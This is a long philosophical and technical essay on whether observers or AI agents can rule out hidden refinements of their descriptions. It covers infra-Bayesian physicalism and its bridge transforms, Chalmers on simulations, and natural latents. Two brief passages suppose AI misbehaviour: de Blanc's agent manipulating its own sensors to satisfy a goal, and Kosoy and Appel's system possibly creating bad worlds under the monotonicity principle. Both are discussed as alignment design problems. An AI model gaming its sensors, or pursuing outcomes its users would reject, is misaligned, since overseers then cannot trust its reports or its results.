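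But this argument doesn't show how long to wait. Someone could expect a change on a particular date a thousand years away, switch to "green" only if it failed to happen, and still converge. One reply is to require as few changes of mind as possible. Someone who starts with "green" changes her mind at most once, while someone who starts with a particular date may have to change hers twice. The conclusion also depends on which histories are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for some other sets of possibilities, the same analysis favors predicting "grue".

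Bayesian methods and convergent ones can conflict when the observer has limited computing power. *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) describes a theory that makes a definite prediction at every stage, but whose predictions no program can fully work out. A program can still refute the theory if it is false, and will never reject it if it is true. Roughly, the program can check the observations against one another, as someone might find an error in a crossword without knowing the solution. An agent who follows Bayes' rule must give a theory zero probability as soon as the evidence contradicts it, so the agent must recognize every contradiction immediately. Kelly and Schulte conclude that even highly idealized Bayesian agents cannot match the reliability of some ordinary programs.

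### What convergence cannot reach

For some questions about refinements, no method is guaranteed even to converge to the right answer. Schulte and Juhl consider whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. A demon who controls the discoveries could reveal new particles until the observer concludes that there are infinitely many, then stop until she concludes that there are finitely many, and so on. The demon can make any answer she settles on false, and she also fails if she never settles, so every method fails in some possible history.

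If each discovery reveals one more level of nature, the question of whether the levels ever end has the same structure. An observer can answer "they end" in any year without a discovery and "they go on" in any year with one. If the levels end, she will eventually settle on the right answer, but if they go on and long gaps separate the discoveries, she will keep changing her mind. No method does better in every case.

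Gold proved a similar limit for language learning. If a child hears example sentences but is never told which strings of words are not sentences, no method can identify the language in every case when the possibilities include all finite languages and even one infinite one. If she guesses the infinite language too readily, she will be wrong about some finite language she has already heard in full. If she keeps guessing finite languages, she will never identify the infinite one. An observer looking for refinements is in much the same position, because observations sometimes reveal a hidden level but never show that there are no more.

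These failures occur even though every particle or sentence eventually turns up in the record. Convergence also does not cover refinements that never leave a trace in the record, such as idle ones, the numerals in the coin-like system, and out-of-range ones if nobody ever creates the necessary conditions. Schulte and Juhl add that a system governed partly by chance might never make a transition it can make, however often an experimenter gives it the opportunity. An experiment can also destroy what it was meant to find, as when a lock jams after a wrong digit.

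### Whether high credence is enough for knowledge

A common reply to the argument is that knowledge does not require certainty. People know where their parked cars are, even though thieves occasionally steal cars. If a tester is 99.99994 per cent sure that a keypad is not a lock, and she is right, it seems pedantic to deny that she knows it. James held that we can know something without knowing for certain that we know it.

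According to this reply, finite evidence cannot certify a description, but that matters less than it might seem. The reply works well for refinements that the evidence has tested. If a coin's supposed memory fails to show up in 75 tosses, two observers who began with very different opinions should both be confident, mostly because of the tosses, that the coin has no such memory.

It works less well for the claim that no refinement remains. The first tester is 99.99994 per cent sure that there is no lock, while the second, with the same record, is 95.6 per cent sure. If knowledge required 99 per cent certainty, only the first would know this, and only because of what she believed before touching the keypad. Even a high probability may not be enough. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of ten million can be even surer that it will lose, but most people would not say she knows this before the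 draw. The food inspector was also 99.99997 per cent sure about the kitchen until she thought of the strips.

Other accounts of knowledge put less weight on probability. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that someone knows a claim if she reached it by a method that would not have led her to believe it if it were false. Schulte and Juhl report that, on a version of this idea, a method can settle a true universal claim only if there is some date by which the data would have refuted the claim had it been false. Suppose the keypad is not a lock, and the only locks its manufacturer makes have four-digit codes. A lock would then have opened early in the test, so the tester knows that she does not have one, even if she has never heard of the manufacturer. If the manufacturer also makes 30-digit locks, she may not know that the keypad is not a lock, although her record and her confidence are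 the same.

An observer could therefore know that her description has no further effects. Whether she does know this depends on what the alternatives would have been like, which she cannot learn from her record. No observer could know in this way that an idle refinement is absent, because she would have believed it was absent even if it had been present.

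## An agent that never rules out hidden programs

An observer with a single prior can become very confident that a keypad is not a lock, but Kosoy's agents can never become confident that the universe is not running a given program, because any description may have refinements. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory she and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, shows how the mere possibility of a refinement prevents this confidence. In its original form, the theory also puts a strange restriction on what an agent can want.

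### What the theory is for

Standard theories of artificial agents draw a sharp line between an agent and its environment. The agent receives observations, chooses actions, and describes the world in terms of what it will observe. Physical laws are instead stated in terms of fields and particles, without reference to an observer, so an agent using them would need extra rules, called bridge rules, to translate the state of the fields into, say, the pixels of its camera. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in an interview that a simple physical theory becomes very complicated once it includes bridge rules, which defeats the purpose of preferring simple hypotheses. This is also why an agent might take seriously the hypothesis about the towel over its camera, since "all pixels are black" is a simple condition in terms of observations but an extremely complicated one in terms of particles.

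Kosoy and Appel's agent instead describes the universe from the outside and then looks for itself in the description. It knows its own program, so it can ask whether the universe runs that program and with what inputs. If a hypothesis implies that the universe runs the agent's program with a view of a red room as input, it predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent therefore needs a way to work out from a physical description which programs are running.

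### Knightian uncertainty

Suppose an agent knows only that a bent coin has a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.6. An agent with a single prior would average over this range, but one with Knightian uncertainty keeps the whole range and judges each option by its worst case. It values a ticket that pays £10 for heads at £3 and a ticket that pays £10 for tails at £4, although the two together would certainly pay £10.

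This caution protects an agent when none of the hypotheses it has considered is true. In Kosoy's example, the agent sees one binary digit a day. The digits on even days follow a pattern, but those on odd days do not fit anything the agent has considered. An ordinary Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd-day digits, and if these are wrong, it may also fail to learn the even-day pattern. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the probabilities of the odd-day digits unspecified. As long as its set of probability distributions includes the true one, it will do at least as well on average as it calculated for the worst case. An agent that is part of the universe needs this protection because it cannot contain a complete model of something larger than itself.

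Kosoy and Appel measure outcomes by losses, which the agent tries to keep low. Their sets also contain partial distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than one, and the missing probability counts as no loss. If a set contains a distribution, it also contains every partial distribution obtained by lowering some of its probabilities.

### When the universe runs a program

The theory starts with a set Γ (gamma) of all possible combinations of program outputs. Each member assigns an output to every program on some list. For two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of these is correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which. Programs that never stop also get an output, which causes no problems because no observation could contradict it.

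There is also a set Φ (phi) of physical states, or of whole histories of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so different hypotheses can describe the universe at different levels of detail. A hypothesis consists of a choice of Φ and a joint belief about Γ and Φ. For example, the agent may not know what a program will output or what number will appear on a screen, but believe that the two will match.

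Under Kosoy's test, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.7 if a program outputs 0, and with probability 0.4 if it outputs 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, so it considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible for each output.

The machine that controls the lamp might ignore the program 70 per cent of the time and turn the lamp on in four out of seven of those cases. The rest of the time, it would run the program and turn the lamp on if the output is 0 and off if it is 1. The lamp would then be on with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and 0.4 if it is 1. A machine that runs the program every time and uses the output to choose which of two biased coins to toss could produce the same probabilities, so nobody could tell the two machines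 apart by watching the lamp.

A machine could ignore the program at most 70 per cent of the time. When it does, the lamp behaves the same way for either output, so these cases can account for no more than the smaller of the two probabilities for each state of the lamp. Those are 0.4 for "on" and 0.3 for "off", which add up to 0.7. The probability that the program does not run could be anything from 0 to 0.7.

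Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this result for one program with two possible outputs. Let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities of the physical states for each output, and let

d = ½ × the sum of |P₀(x) − P₁(x)| over all physical states x.

The highest probability that the program is not running is 1 − d. For the lamp, d is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If the lamp were always on when the output was 0 and always off when it was 1, d would be 1 and the program would certainly be running. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, d would be 0 and the agent could not tell whether the program was running.

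### The bridge transform

The bridge transform extends this test to any number of programs. It adds a set α (alpha), which contains the members of Γ that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. With two programs, α = {00, 01} means the universe runs the first program, which outputs 0, but not the second. If α = {00, 11}, something in the physical world depends on whether the two outputs match, but not on what they are, so neither program fully runs.

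The transform turns a belief about outputs and physical states into a belief about outputs, physical states and α. A distribution belongs to the new belief if every change to the outputs that the physical facts leave open gives a result the agent originally considered possible.

In symbols, let Θ (theta) be the agent's original set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a member of Γ and x is a physical state. The bridge transform Br(Θ) is the set of all distributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

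1. θ gives probability only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the distribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(z, x) is the sum of θ(y, α, x) over all y and α such that s(y) = z and z is a member of α.

The function s replaces each y with another member of Γ. Requiring z to be a member of α discards the cases where the physical facts rule out the replacement.

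For the lamp, α is {0, 1} if the program does not run, and contains only the actual output if it does. Suppose the output is 0, and consider this distribution:

| | Program runs, α = {0} | Program does not run, α = {0, 1} |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lamp off | 0 | 0.3 |

Let s change every output to 1. This discards the 0.3 in the "runs" column, where the physical facts rule out an output of 1, and leaves probabilities of 0.4 for "on" and 0.3 for "off". The agent believes that if the output were 1, these probabilities would be 0.4 and 0.6. Neither remaining probability is higher than the corresponding belief, so the distribution passes, as it does for every other choice of s. If another 0.05 were moved from "runs" to "does not run" in the top row, changing every output to 1 would leave 0.45 for "on", which is above 0.4, and the distribution would fail.

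The test requires Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose the agent instead gave each output a probability of exactly one half. If the program might not be running, changing 0 to 1 in the cases where it isn't would raise the probability of a 1 above one half, which the agent does not consider possible. Every complete distribution in which the program might not run would therefore fail the test. Kosoy says that for ordinary probabilities, the transform more or less implies that all programs are always running.

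The definition may change. Kosoy and Appel say they adopted it mostly because it has convenient mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions using every possible function s. The members of Γ are lists of outputs of particular programs, and an arbitrary function ignores this structure.

### How a hidden bit changes the answer

Suppose the lamp contains a hidden bit that always equals the program's output. The bit is an idle refinement if nobody can ever observe it, but it still settles whether the program is running. The physical state for an output of 0 now always differs from the state for an output of 1, so d is 1, and the highest probability that the program is not running falls from 0.7 to 0.

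Other hidden bits have smaller effects:

| Detail added to the lamp | Highest probability that the program is not running |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| A bit set by a fair coin | 0.7 |
| A bit that equals the output 90 per cent of the time | 0.2 |
| A bit that always equals the output | 0 |

The coin toss makes no difference because one could add it without knowing anything about the program. Kosoy and Appel prove that extra detail makes no difference whenever it depends on the programs' outputs only through the coarse state.

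The coarse description has to allow for all these possibilities. If it implied, for example, a probability of at least 0.1 that the program was not running, it would contradict the description with the perfectly matched bit, even though the two agree about the lamp. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform never creates such a conflict. Applying it to a refined description and then ignoring the extra detail gives only distributions that are already in the transform of the coarse description. Someone could add a matching bit for any program, so the transform of any description must allow that the program is running.

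This also follows directly from the definition. We can move some of the probability in a distribution that passes the test from "does not run" to "runs". More generally, we can replace a set α with a smaller set that still contains the actual outputs. The change can only increase the number of cases that the second condition discards, so the probabilities in θₛ stay the same or fall. Θ contains every distribution with lower probabilities, so the new distribution passes too. Kosoy and Appel call this property downward closure.

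The agent is therefore like someone testing one of Moore's machines, who can find a minimum number of states but no maximum. It can conclude that the lamp's program runs with probability at least 0.3, but can never put an upper limit below 1 on that probability.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has the same limit. It models an agent that makes a series of quantum measurements, and considers the probability that the universe contains a copy of the agent that saw a particular series of results. The highest probability that such a copy exists is always 1, because a richer description could include another copy that saw those results. The highest probability that no such copy exists is more informative, because it is close to 1 for sets of results that quantum theory makes very unlikely and close to 0 for those it makes very likely.

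### The monotonicity principle

The agent judges each option by its worst case, so its inability to rule out programs affects its preferences. Suppose it loses 1 unit if the lamp's program runs and nothing if it does not. However the agent changes the lamp, its set will still contain a distribution in which the program certainly runs, so its worst-case loss will still be 1.

Now suppose the agent loses 1 unit if the program does not run. The worst-case loss is 0.7, but the agent can reduce it, for example by rewiring the lamp to be on with probability 0.9 for an output of 0 and 0.1 for an output of 1. The highest probability that the program is not running, and therefore the worst-case loss, would fall to 0.2. So the agent may have a reason to make a program run, but never to stop one.

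If an agent assigned a loss of 10 to a program running and 3 to it not running, the worst case would be 10 either way, so it would act as if both losses were 10. Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function is equivalent in this way to one that never increases when more programs run. They therefore require losses to have this form from the start, and call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

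To show what the principle permits, Kosoy describes an agent with no memory that cares only about its own experiences. It can have just two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. It may prefer either experience to the other, but it can never consider having both worse than having only one, or having one worse than having neither.

For an agent that cares only about itself, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. Copies with exactly the same experiences make no difference, because in this theory it matters only whether a program runs, not how many copies of it run. For an agent that cares about others, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of everything it values. Such an agent cannot consider any world worse than nothing, or regret the creation of a separate world, however miserable its inhabitants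 are.

The principle also undermines Kosoy's example of suffering people beneath the quantum fields. An agent that obeys the principle can never be sure that no such people exist, but it also cannot prefer that they not exist.

### Four responses to the principle

Many people can imagine lives or worlds worse than nothing, and they don't seem confused when they do. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. In the original work, she and Appel had suggested four responses, listed roughly from most to least plausible.

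The one they considered most plausible is that people are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to see their own minds as ordinary parts of the universe, and people took centuries to begin doing so. The theory might then need an additional part for agents that treat their own point of view as special. Kosoy later sketched an AI system that would treat its user's point of view as special. The user's preferences would not have to obey the monotonicity principle, but the system would need complex bridge rules for the user. This response might explain where people's preferences come from, but it does not show that the preferences are mistaken, because someone can prefer that a suffering person did not exist without thinking that minds are outside physics.

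Another possibility is that something is wrong with the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel noted an easy repair but expected it to cause other problems.

The third response relies on uncertainty about death. No agent has died before, so a reasonable agent should give some probability to experiences afterwards. Death would then rank above the worst possible outcome. On this view, a person who would choose a painless death over prolonged torture may have a prior that favours an afterlife. But many people who would make that choice firmly believe that death is the end.

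The last response is to accept the principle and its consequences.

Kosoy and Appel also considered an AI system that learned a user's preferences and then applied them in a form that obeyed the principle. They thought the results would usually be close to what the user wanted. The system might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but something would already have gone terribly wrong if those were the only options. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, because the bad ones would not count against the plan. Kosoy and Appel saw little reason for a system to do this, except perhaps as a compromise between users. For example, it might give Alice and Bob a world each, and Alice's might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

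### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle. Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics. He calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform.

The conservative transform starts with the result of the liberal one and keeps only the distributions in which as little as possible is running. More precisely, it keeps a distribution if moving any of its probability to larger sets α, or adding to its probabilities, would take it outside the liberal transform. It then adds every distribution that results from changing outputs in ways the physical facts leave open, so that the agent still considers every output possible for a program that is not running. Finally, it adds all mixtures of these distributions and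 all partial distributions with lower probabilities.

Kosoy describes this as assuming that a program does not run unless the agent's hypothesis contains a reason why it must. Some constraints remain. For example, if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run. But a hypothesis can now imply that a program is not running, and an agent can prefer that it not run.

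Ogren does not discuss the lamp, but the result follows from his definition. If the output is 0, the only complete distribution that remains is the one in the table for the original lamp, where the program runs with probability 0.3. The same calculation for an output of 1 gives 0.3. Every other complete distribution in the conservative transform is a mixture of these two, so the program runs with probability exactly 0.3 in all of them, and the transform does not include the distribution in which it certainly runs.

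An agent that loses 1 unit if the program runs has a worst-case loss of 0.35, slightly above 0.3 because some partial distributions give the program a higher probability of running. The agent can now reduce its worst-case loss to 0 by rewiring the lamp to ignore the program completely.

The conservative transform has a drawback if the lamp contains a hidden bit that always equals the output. It then implies, as the liberal transform does, that the program certainly runs. Adding a detail that makes no difference to the lamp therefore raises the probability of running from 0.3 to 1. The coarse description allowed for this possibility under the liberal transform but ruled it out under the conservative one.

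Ogren gives a simpler counterexample, in which the agent learns about a program's output instead of adding physical detail. Suppose there is one program, which outputs 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state. At first, the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about both. The liberal transform allows the program to be running or not, while the conservative transform implies that it is certainly not running, because the physical state is the same for either output.

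Then the agent learns that the output is 1. If the physical facts still allowed an output of 2, changing the output to 2 would give something that the agent no longer considers possible. The program must therefore be running under either transform. The agent that uses the conservative transform was certain that the program was not running, and is now certain that it is, only because it has become less uncertain.

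Kosoy and Appel had pointed out that an agent is part of the universe, so if it has learned a fact, the physical world contains that information. This makes the final answer easier to accept, because it seems less odd that learning an output could affect whether the universe runs a program. But it does not explain why the conservative transform had ruled that answer out.

The easy repair that Kosoy and Appel described in 2021 was very similar to this one. They warned that it would make the theory incompatible with refinements, and they expected it to harm an agent's ability to learn in some way. Ogren's counterexample confirms the incompatibility. Nobody has shown whether learning would suffer, but the lamp example suggests how it could. An infra-Bayesian agent's guarantee applies only if the true probabilities are in its set. With the liberal transform, finding a refinement cannot take the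 true probabilities outside the set, because the set already allowed for every refinement. With the conservative transform, an agent that did not know about the bit would calculate a worst-case loss of 0.35 when its actual loss was certain to be 1.

The conservative transform therefore does not let an agent certify that a program is not running. The agent assumes a limit on what may be hidden, just as a tester might assume a maximum number of states. The assumption may be sensible, and it allows much more ordinary preferences, but the evidence does not establish it.

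### What nobody has proved about learning

Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she and Appel had not yet proved any limits on how much a physicalist agent would lose while learning, though she thought they could prove simple ones. For example, if an agent can perform an experiment that adds almost nothing to its loss and shows which universe it is in, its total loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start. Three years later, Ogren still considered the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Researchers first need a suitable definition of regret, the difference between an agent's loss and the loss it could have achieved if it had known the truth. Then they need to prove that regret becomes small.

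One obstacle is that some mistakes are permanent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In one, a particular first move leads to the lowest possible loss forever, while any other move leads to the highest possible loss forever. In the other, the results are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because it learns which one it is in only after its first move has fixed its loss. Neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when such traps may exist.

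Kosoy proposes to solve this by having the agent learn about programs before it deals with the physical world. A simulator runs whatever programs a learner requests. The learner uses the results to write a program for a controller, which then interacts with the outside world. The learner has no contact with that world during training, so it can experiment without falling into a trap. Kosoy's definition of successful learning requires the agent's average regret to approach zero as training gets longer.

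This definition sets a standard for agents but does not prove that any agent meets it. It also leaves out the side effects of running programs during training, which matter a great deal in a theory where the agent cares about which programs run. One of the simulated programs might be a suffering person.

Another problem appears when the set of physical states is infinite. Suppose a pointer is at exactly 0 if a program outputs 0, and at a distance of 1/n from there if it outputs 1. However large n is, the output can be read from the pointer's position, so the program certainly runs. But if the distance is exactly zero, the pointer is in the same place for either output, and the program may not run at all. Kosoy and Appel prove that such a sudden change cannot occur when the set of states is finite, and they expect a weaker form of continuity to hold when it is infinite. An observer whose instruments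 have limited precision could not distinguish a small enough distance from zero, so she could not tell whether the program certainly runs or may not run.

There is also no proof that either bridge transform is the right one. Ogren suggests looking for a list of reasonable properties that only one transform could have. The two existing transforms show that some desirable properties conflict. The liberal one is compatible with every refinement but cannot imply that a program is not running, while the conservative one can imply this but is incompatible with some refinements.

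Researchers have made more practical progress with infra-Bayesian agents in general. By 2026, they had built one that chooses actions by their worst-case expected value, and it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in a test environment. This result is evidence about how such agents make decisions, not about the bridge transform.

Kosoy now calls the theory formal computational realism, and the new version no longer requires agents to obey the monotonicity principle. She thinks the principle still reflects something true about learning. She expects that agents will be unable to learn with confidence that a program is not running, and that this will limit what anyone can prove about how well they learn.

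## What survives when a refinement is found, and how to act before then

An agent that can never rule out a refinement still has to act, and it may one day find one. How much the discovery matters depends on which of the agent's beliefs and goals require its present description to be final. A cook who learns that water consists of molecules has to give up the belief that water has no smaller parts, but she can go on boiling eggs as before because none of her recipes depend on that belief.

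### Ordinary beliefs and a computer beneath physics

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2005) supposes a much stranger discovery, that computation underlies all of physics, with a level of bits beneath quarks and electrons. Chalmers thinks people would then have learned what tables and chairs are made of, though many would conclude that tables and chairs do not really exist. Electrons would still exist, just as molecules exist even though they consist of something more basic. People who thought electrons were fundamental would be wrong about that, but their belief that they have hands would still be true.

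He extends this to simulations, arguing that if computation can underlie real physical objects, it should not matter who built the computer or why. A lifelong simulation whose objects cause our experiences in the right way would be a real physical world with an unexpected foundation.

Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, explains why so many beliefs would survive. On his account, "mass" means whatever property plays a certain role in the laws of physics and in causing our experiences. If we live in a detailed simulation, a property of its data plays that role, so that property is mass. He applies the argument only to positive claims, such as "there is a two-kilogram object three metres from me", because a simulated world has more beneath and around it than its inhabitants realize. Beliefs that depend on a description being final may therefore fail. The claim that nothing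 else exists would be false, and the claims that mass is fundamental and that the laws of nature have no exceptions might be too, since whoever runs the computer could change those laws.

Some ordinary beliefs could also be false if the lower layer covers only part of the world. Chalmers says that in a simulation of the solar system alone, people would be right about the computers on their desks and wrong about many distant stars. Someone who entered a simulation yesterday, and now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino, would be wrong about where she is but right about where she was born.

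The main objection to his view is about space. Terry Horgan holds that we know spatial relations directly from experience. When we judge that a chair is two metres away, we mean that particular relation, and data in a computer cannot have that relation to each other, however well they reproduce its effects. Christopher Peacocke makes a related point with a two-dimensional world of sounds, where sounds affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch plays part of the role of a third dimension there, but it is not a direction in space. If Horgan is right, people in a simulation are mistaken about the size, shape and position of everything around them.

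In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers replies that physics has already shown that space is not as it appears. It seems to be absolute and Euclidean, and according to relativity it is neither. Yet a basketball player over six feet tall is still over six feet tall. Chalmers thinks that if we discovered that one of the three dimensions we see and move through had been pitch all along, we would say that the dimension consists of pitch.

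The example from relativity shows that ordinary claims about height can survive a large change in physics. It is less clear whether they would survive the discovery that nothing in the lower layer is spatial. That depends on what the words in those claims mean, which no experiment will settle. But the objection applies only to non-spatial layers, and the discovery of quarks, for example, gave no reason to doubt the positions of protons.

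Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, raises a different problem, about words that apply both inside and outside a simulation. Suppose a brain in a vat in Tucson, Arizona, has the experiences of someone in a rainy village and thinks, "I am not in a desert city." Its word "Tucson" may refer to a simulated place, but "desert" and "city" are general words that seem to apply to real deserts and cities too. The belief then seems true of the simulated village but false of the vat's actual location. Hanley concludes that Chalmers has not defeated scepticism, because we cannot tell how many of our words have this problem.

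### When a coarse description stays usable

Even if a belief survives, the description it belongs to may no longer predict well enough. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions under which a coarse description is self-contained. Let X be a detailed process and Z the coarse process obtained by grouping X's states.

Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does:

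I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The letters in the original four-state system meet this condition. In the altered version, where a2 leaves A slightly more often than a1, they narrowly fail it. Someone who already knows the current letter would gain only about 0.0015 bits about the next one by seeing the numeral, so for most purposes she could keep using the letters alone.

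Causal closure is about controlling a system as well as predicting it. We can group the histories of X by what they imply about the future of Z, and group the histories of Z the same way. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. Every difference that matters to the future of Z is then a difference in Z. For example, a programmer whose computer runs c = a + b can make c equal 7 by setting a to 3 and b to 4, without needing to know anything about the electrons in the computer's transistors. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent.

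Computational closure is a weaker condition, requiring only that merging the causal states of X (groups of histories that lead to the same predictions) gives the causal states of Z. Someone who has the theory of X can then derive the theory of Z from it. Rosas and colleagues prove that an informationally closed grouping of states is always computationally closed, but that the reverse is not always true.

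In the coin-like system, for example, the detailed process has two causal states, one for each numeral, while the memoryless letters have only one. Merging the two numeral states gives the letters' single state, so the letters are computationally closed, even though they leave out everything that would help predict them. Computational closure can also depend on how a system starts. If someone sets the numeral to 1, the next letter is certain to be A, and the letters no longer behave like a fair coin. Informational closure does not fail in this way, because it corresponds to strong lumpability.

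These conditions compare a coarse description with a known, more detailed one, so nobody can use them to show that an undiscovered level is harmless. Rosas and colleagues note that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the detailed level is fully observed; otherwise, it is a best guess. Once someone finds a refinement, they can use the conditions to calculate whether the old description is closed with respect to it and, if so, keep using the old description.

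### Variables that a later theory must be able to express

Before scientists find a refinement, they would also like to know which of their concepts will carry over. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a variable that is guaranteed to be computable from Bob's, whatever his are.

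Her variable has to meet two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent once the variable's value is known, so that the variable accounts for the whole connection between them. Redundancy requires that X₁ alone and X₂ alone each be enough to determine the variable. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Temperature is an approximate example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated portions reveals the temperature of both. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

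Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every natural latent. Bob's variable has to account for everything the two portions of gas have in common. Each portion reveals the temperature, so temperature is one of those things, and Bob's variable must determine it. A physicist in 1800 who thought heat was a fluid could have expected to be able to recover the temperature from any later theory that explained why the portions match.

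They also prove that no other variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because once X₁ is known it is fixed and can't be correlated with X₂. He could use X₂ for the same reason. So if Alice can always work out her variable from Bob's, she can work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The batches nearly always agree. Knowing the majority side in the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. The theorem then implies that anyone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

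Alice's guarantee is only that she can recover her variable from Bob's. His may contain any amount of extra detail, including an idle refinement, which she can ignore. The guarantee assumes that Bob agrees with her predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they divide the observations in the same way, and that his variable fully explains the connection between the two parts. It does not apply if Bob has a predictive refinement that greatly changes the forecasts for X₁ and X₂.

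There may also be no natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but we can't precisely infer any shared quantity from either height alone. Whatever hidden variable Alice uses to explain this correlation, Bob could have an equally accurate model that does not determine her variable.

### Goals stated in an outdated description

A new description can leave an agent unsure what it wants. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal. A designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which do not change with the theory, but the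 agent might then manipulate its sensors instead of changing the world.

De Blanc's solution is to translate new states into old ones. Let U give the value of each state in the old description, and let φ assign to each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The value of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution.

If the new description is a refinement, φ is the coarse-graining that discards the extra detail. An agent that wants a lamp to be on has no difficulty when it learns that the lamp also contains a hidden bit. Cases where the new description contradicts the old one are harder. For these, De Blanc looks for two maps, φ and one in the opposite direction, that let each model stand in for the other as well as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get almost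 the same prediction as the new model gives. The sensor readings should also match. A program searches for the two maps that make the total error smallest.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five places. In the best of ten searches, φ matched the two ends with the old ends and the places next to them with the old middle places. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old middle places. The agent therefore gives a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as one would hope.

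This was an easy case, because the agent's sensors could detect the place it cared about. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also works only for models with finitely many states and for agents whose sensors and possible actions stay the same.

A further limitation is that de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. Suppose the new model adds a hidden bit that affects nothing else. Swapping the bit's two values leaves the structure the same, so φ must treat them alike, and the agent will be indifferent to the bit even if it records whether someone is suffering.

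### How much testing is worth its price

An agent also has to decide how hard to look for refinements. After the two keypad testers, Ruth and Maya, had covered every 20-digit code, Ruth still put the probability of a lock at 6.4 in ten million, and Maya put it at 4.4 per cent. Ruth's prior halves with each extra digit in the code, while Maya's falls much more slowly.

Suppose that an undetected lock costs £1 million, that finding it prevents the whole loss, and that each press costs a thousandth of a penny. To cover every 21-digit code, each tester needs at least 1,048,577 more presses, which cost about £10.49. Ruth thinks these presses have about a 3.2 in ten million chance of revealing a lock, so they save her only 32 pence on average, and she should have stopped earlier. Maya puts the chance at about 0.19 per cent, which makes the presses worth £1,910 to her, so she should continue.

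Each extra digit doubles the cost of the test, while the expected saving falls. If they had planned their tests from the start, they would have stopped at these points:

| | Ruth | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Longest codes worth covering | 18 digits | 27 digits |
| Presses | about 262,000 | about 134 million |
| Total cost | £2.62 | £1,342 |
| Credence in a lock when she stops | 2.5 in a million | 3.3% |

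Maya stops while her expected loss is still more than £33,000, because covering 28-digit codes would cost another £1,342 and reduce that loss by only about £1,118. She still isn't confident that there is no lock, but trying more codes is a poor way to find one. She would do better to spend the money on opening the case or buying insurance.

An agent with Knightian uncertainty whose set contains just these two priors would follow Maya's plan, because her prior always gives the higher expected loss. If its set instead contained every way of dividing the probability among code lengths, the worst case would be a code too long for the test to find, however long the test was. Testing would never reduce the worst-case loss, so the agent would not test at all. It has a reason to test only if it treats some code lengths as less likely than others.

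Testing for an idle refinement has no value, however much is at stake. A test is valuable only if some possible result would change what the agent does, and no result can change the agent's odds on an idle refinement.

### Tests that cannot be undone

So far, a test has cost only the price of the presses. But suppose that entering the right code sets off an alarm that costs £1 million. The test then causes the loss it was meant to prevent. If nobody needs to use the keypad, the tester should leave it alone, since an out-of-range refinement does no harm until someone creates the condition that triggers it. If other people will press the keys anyway, she can still test it to choose when and where the alarm goes off.

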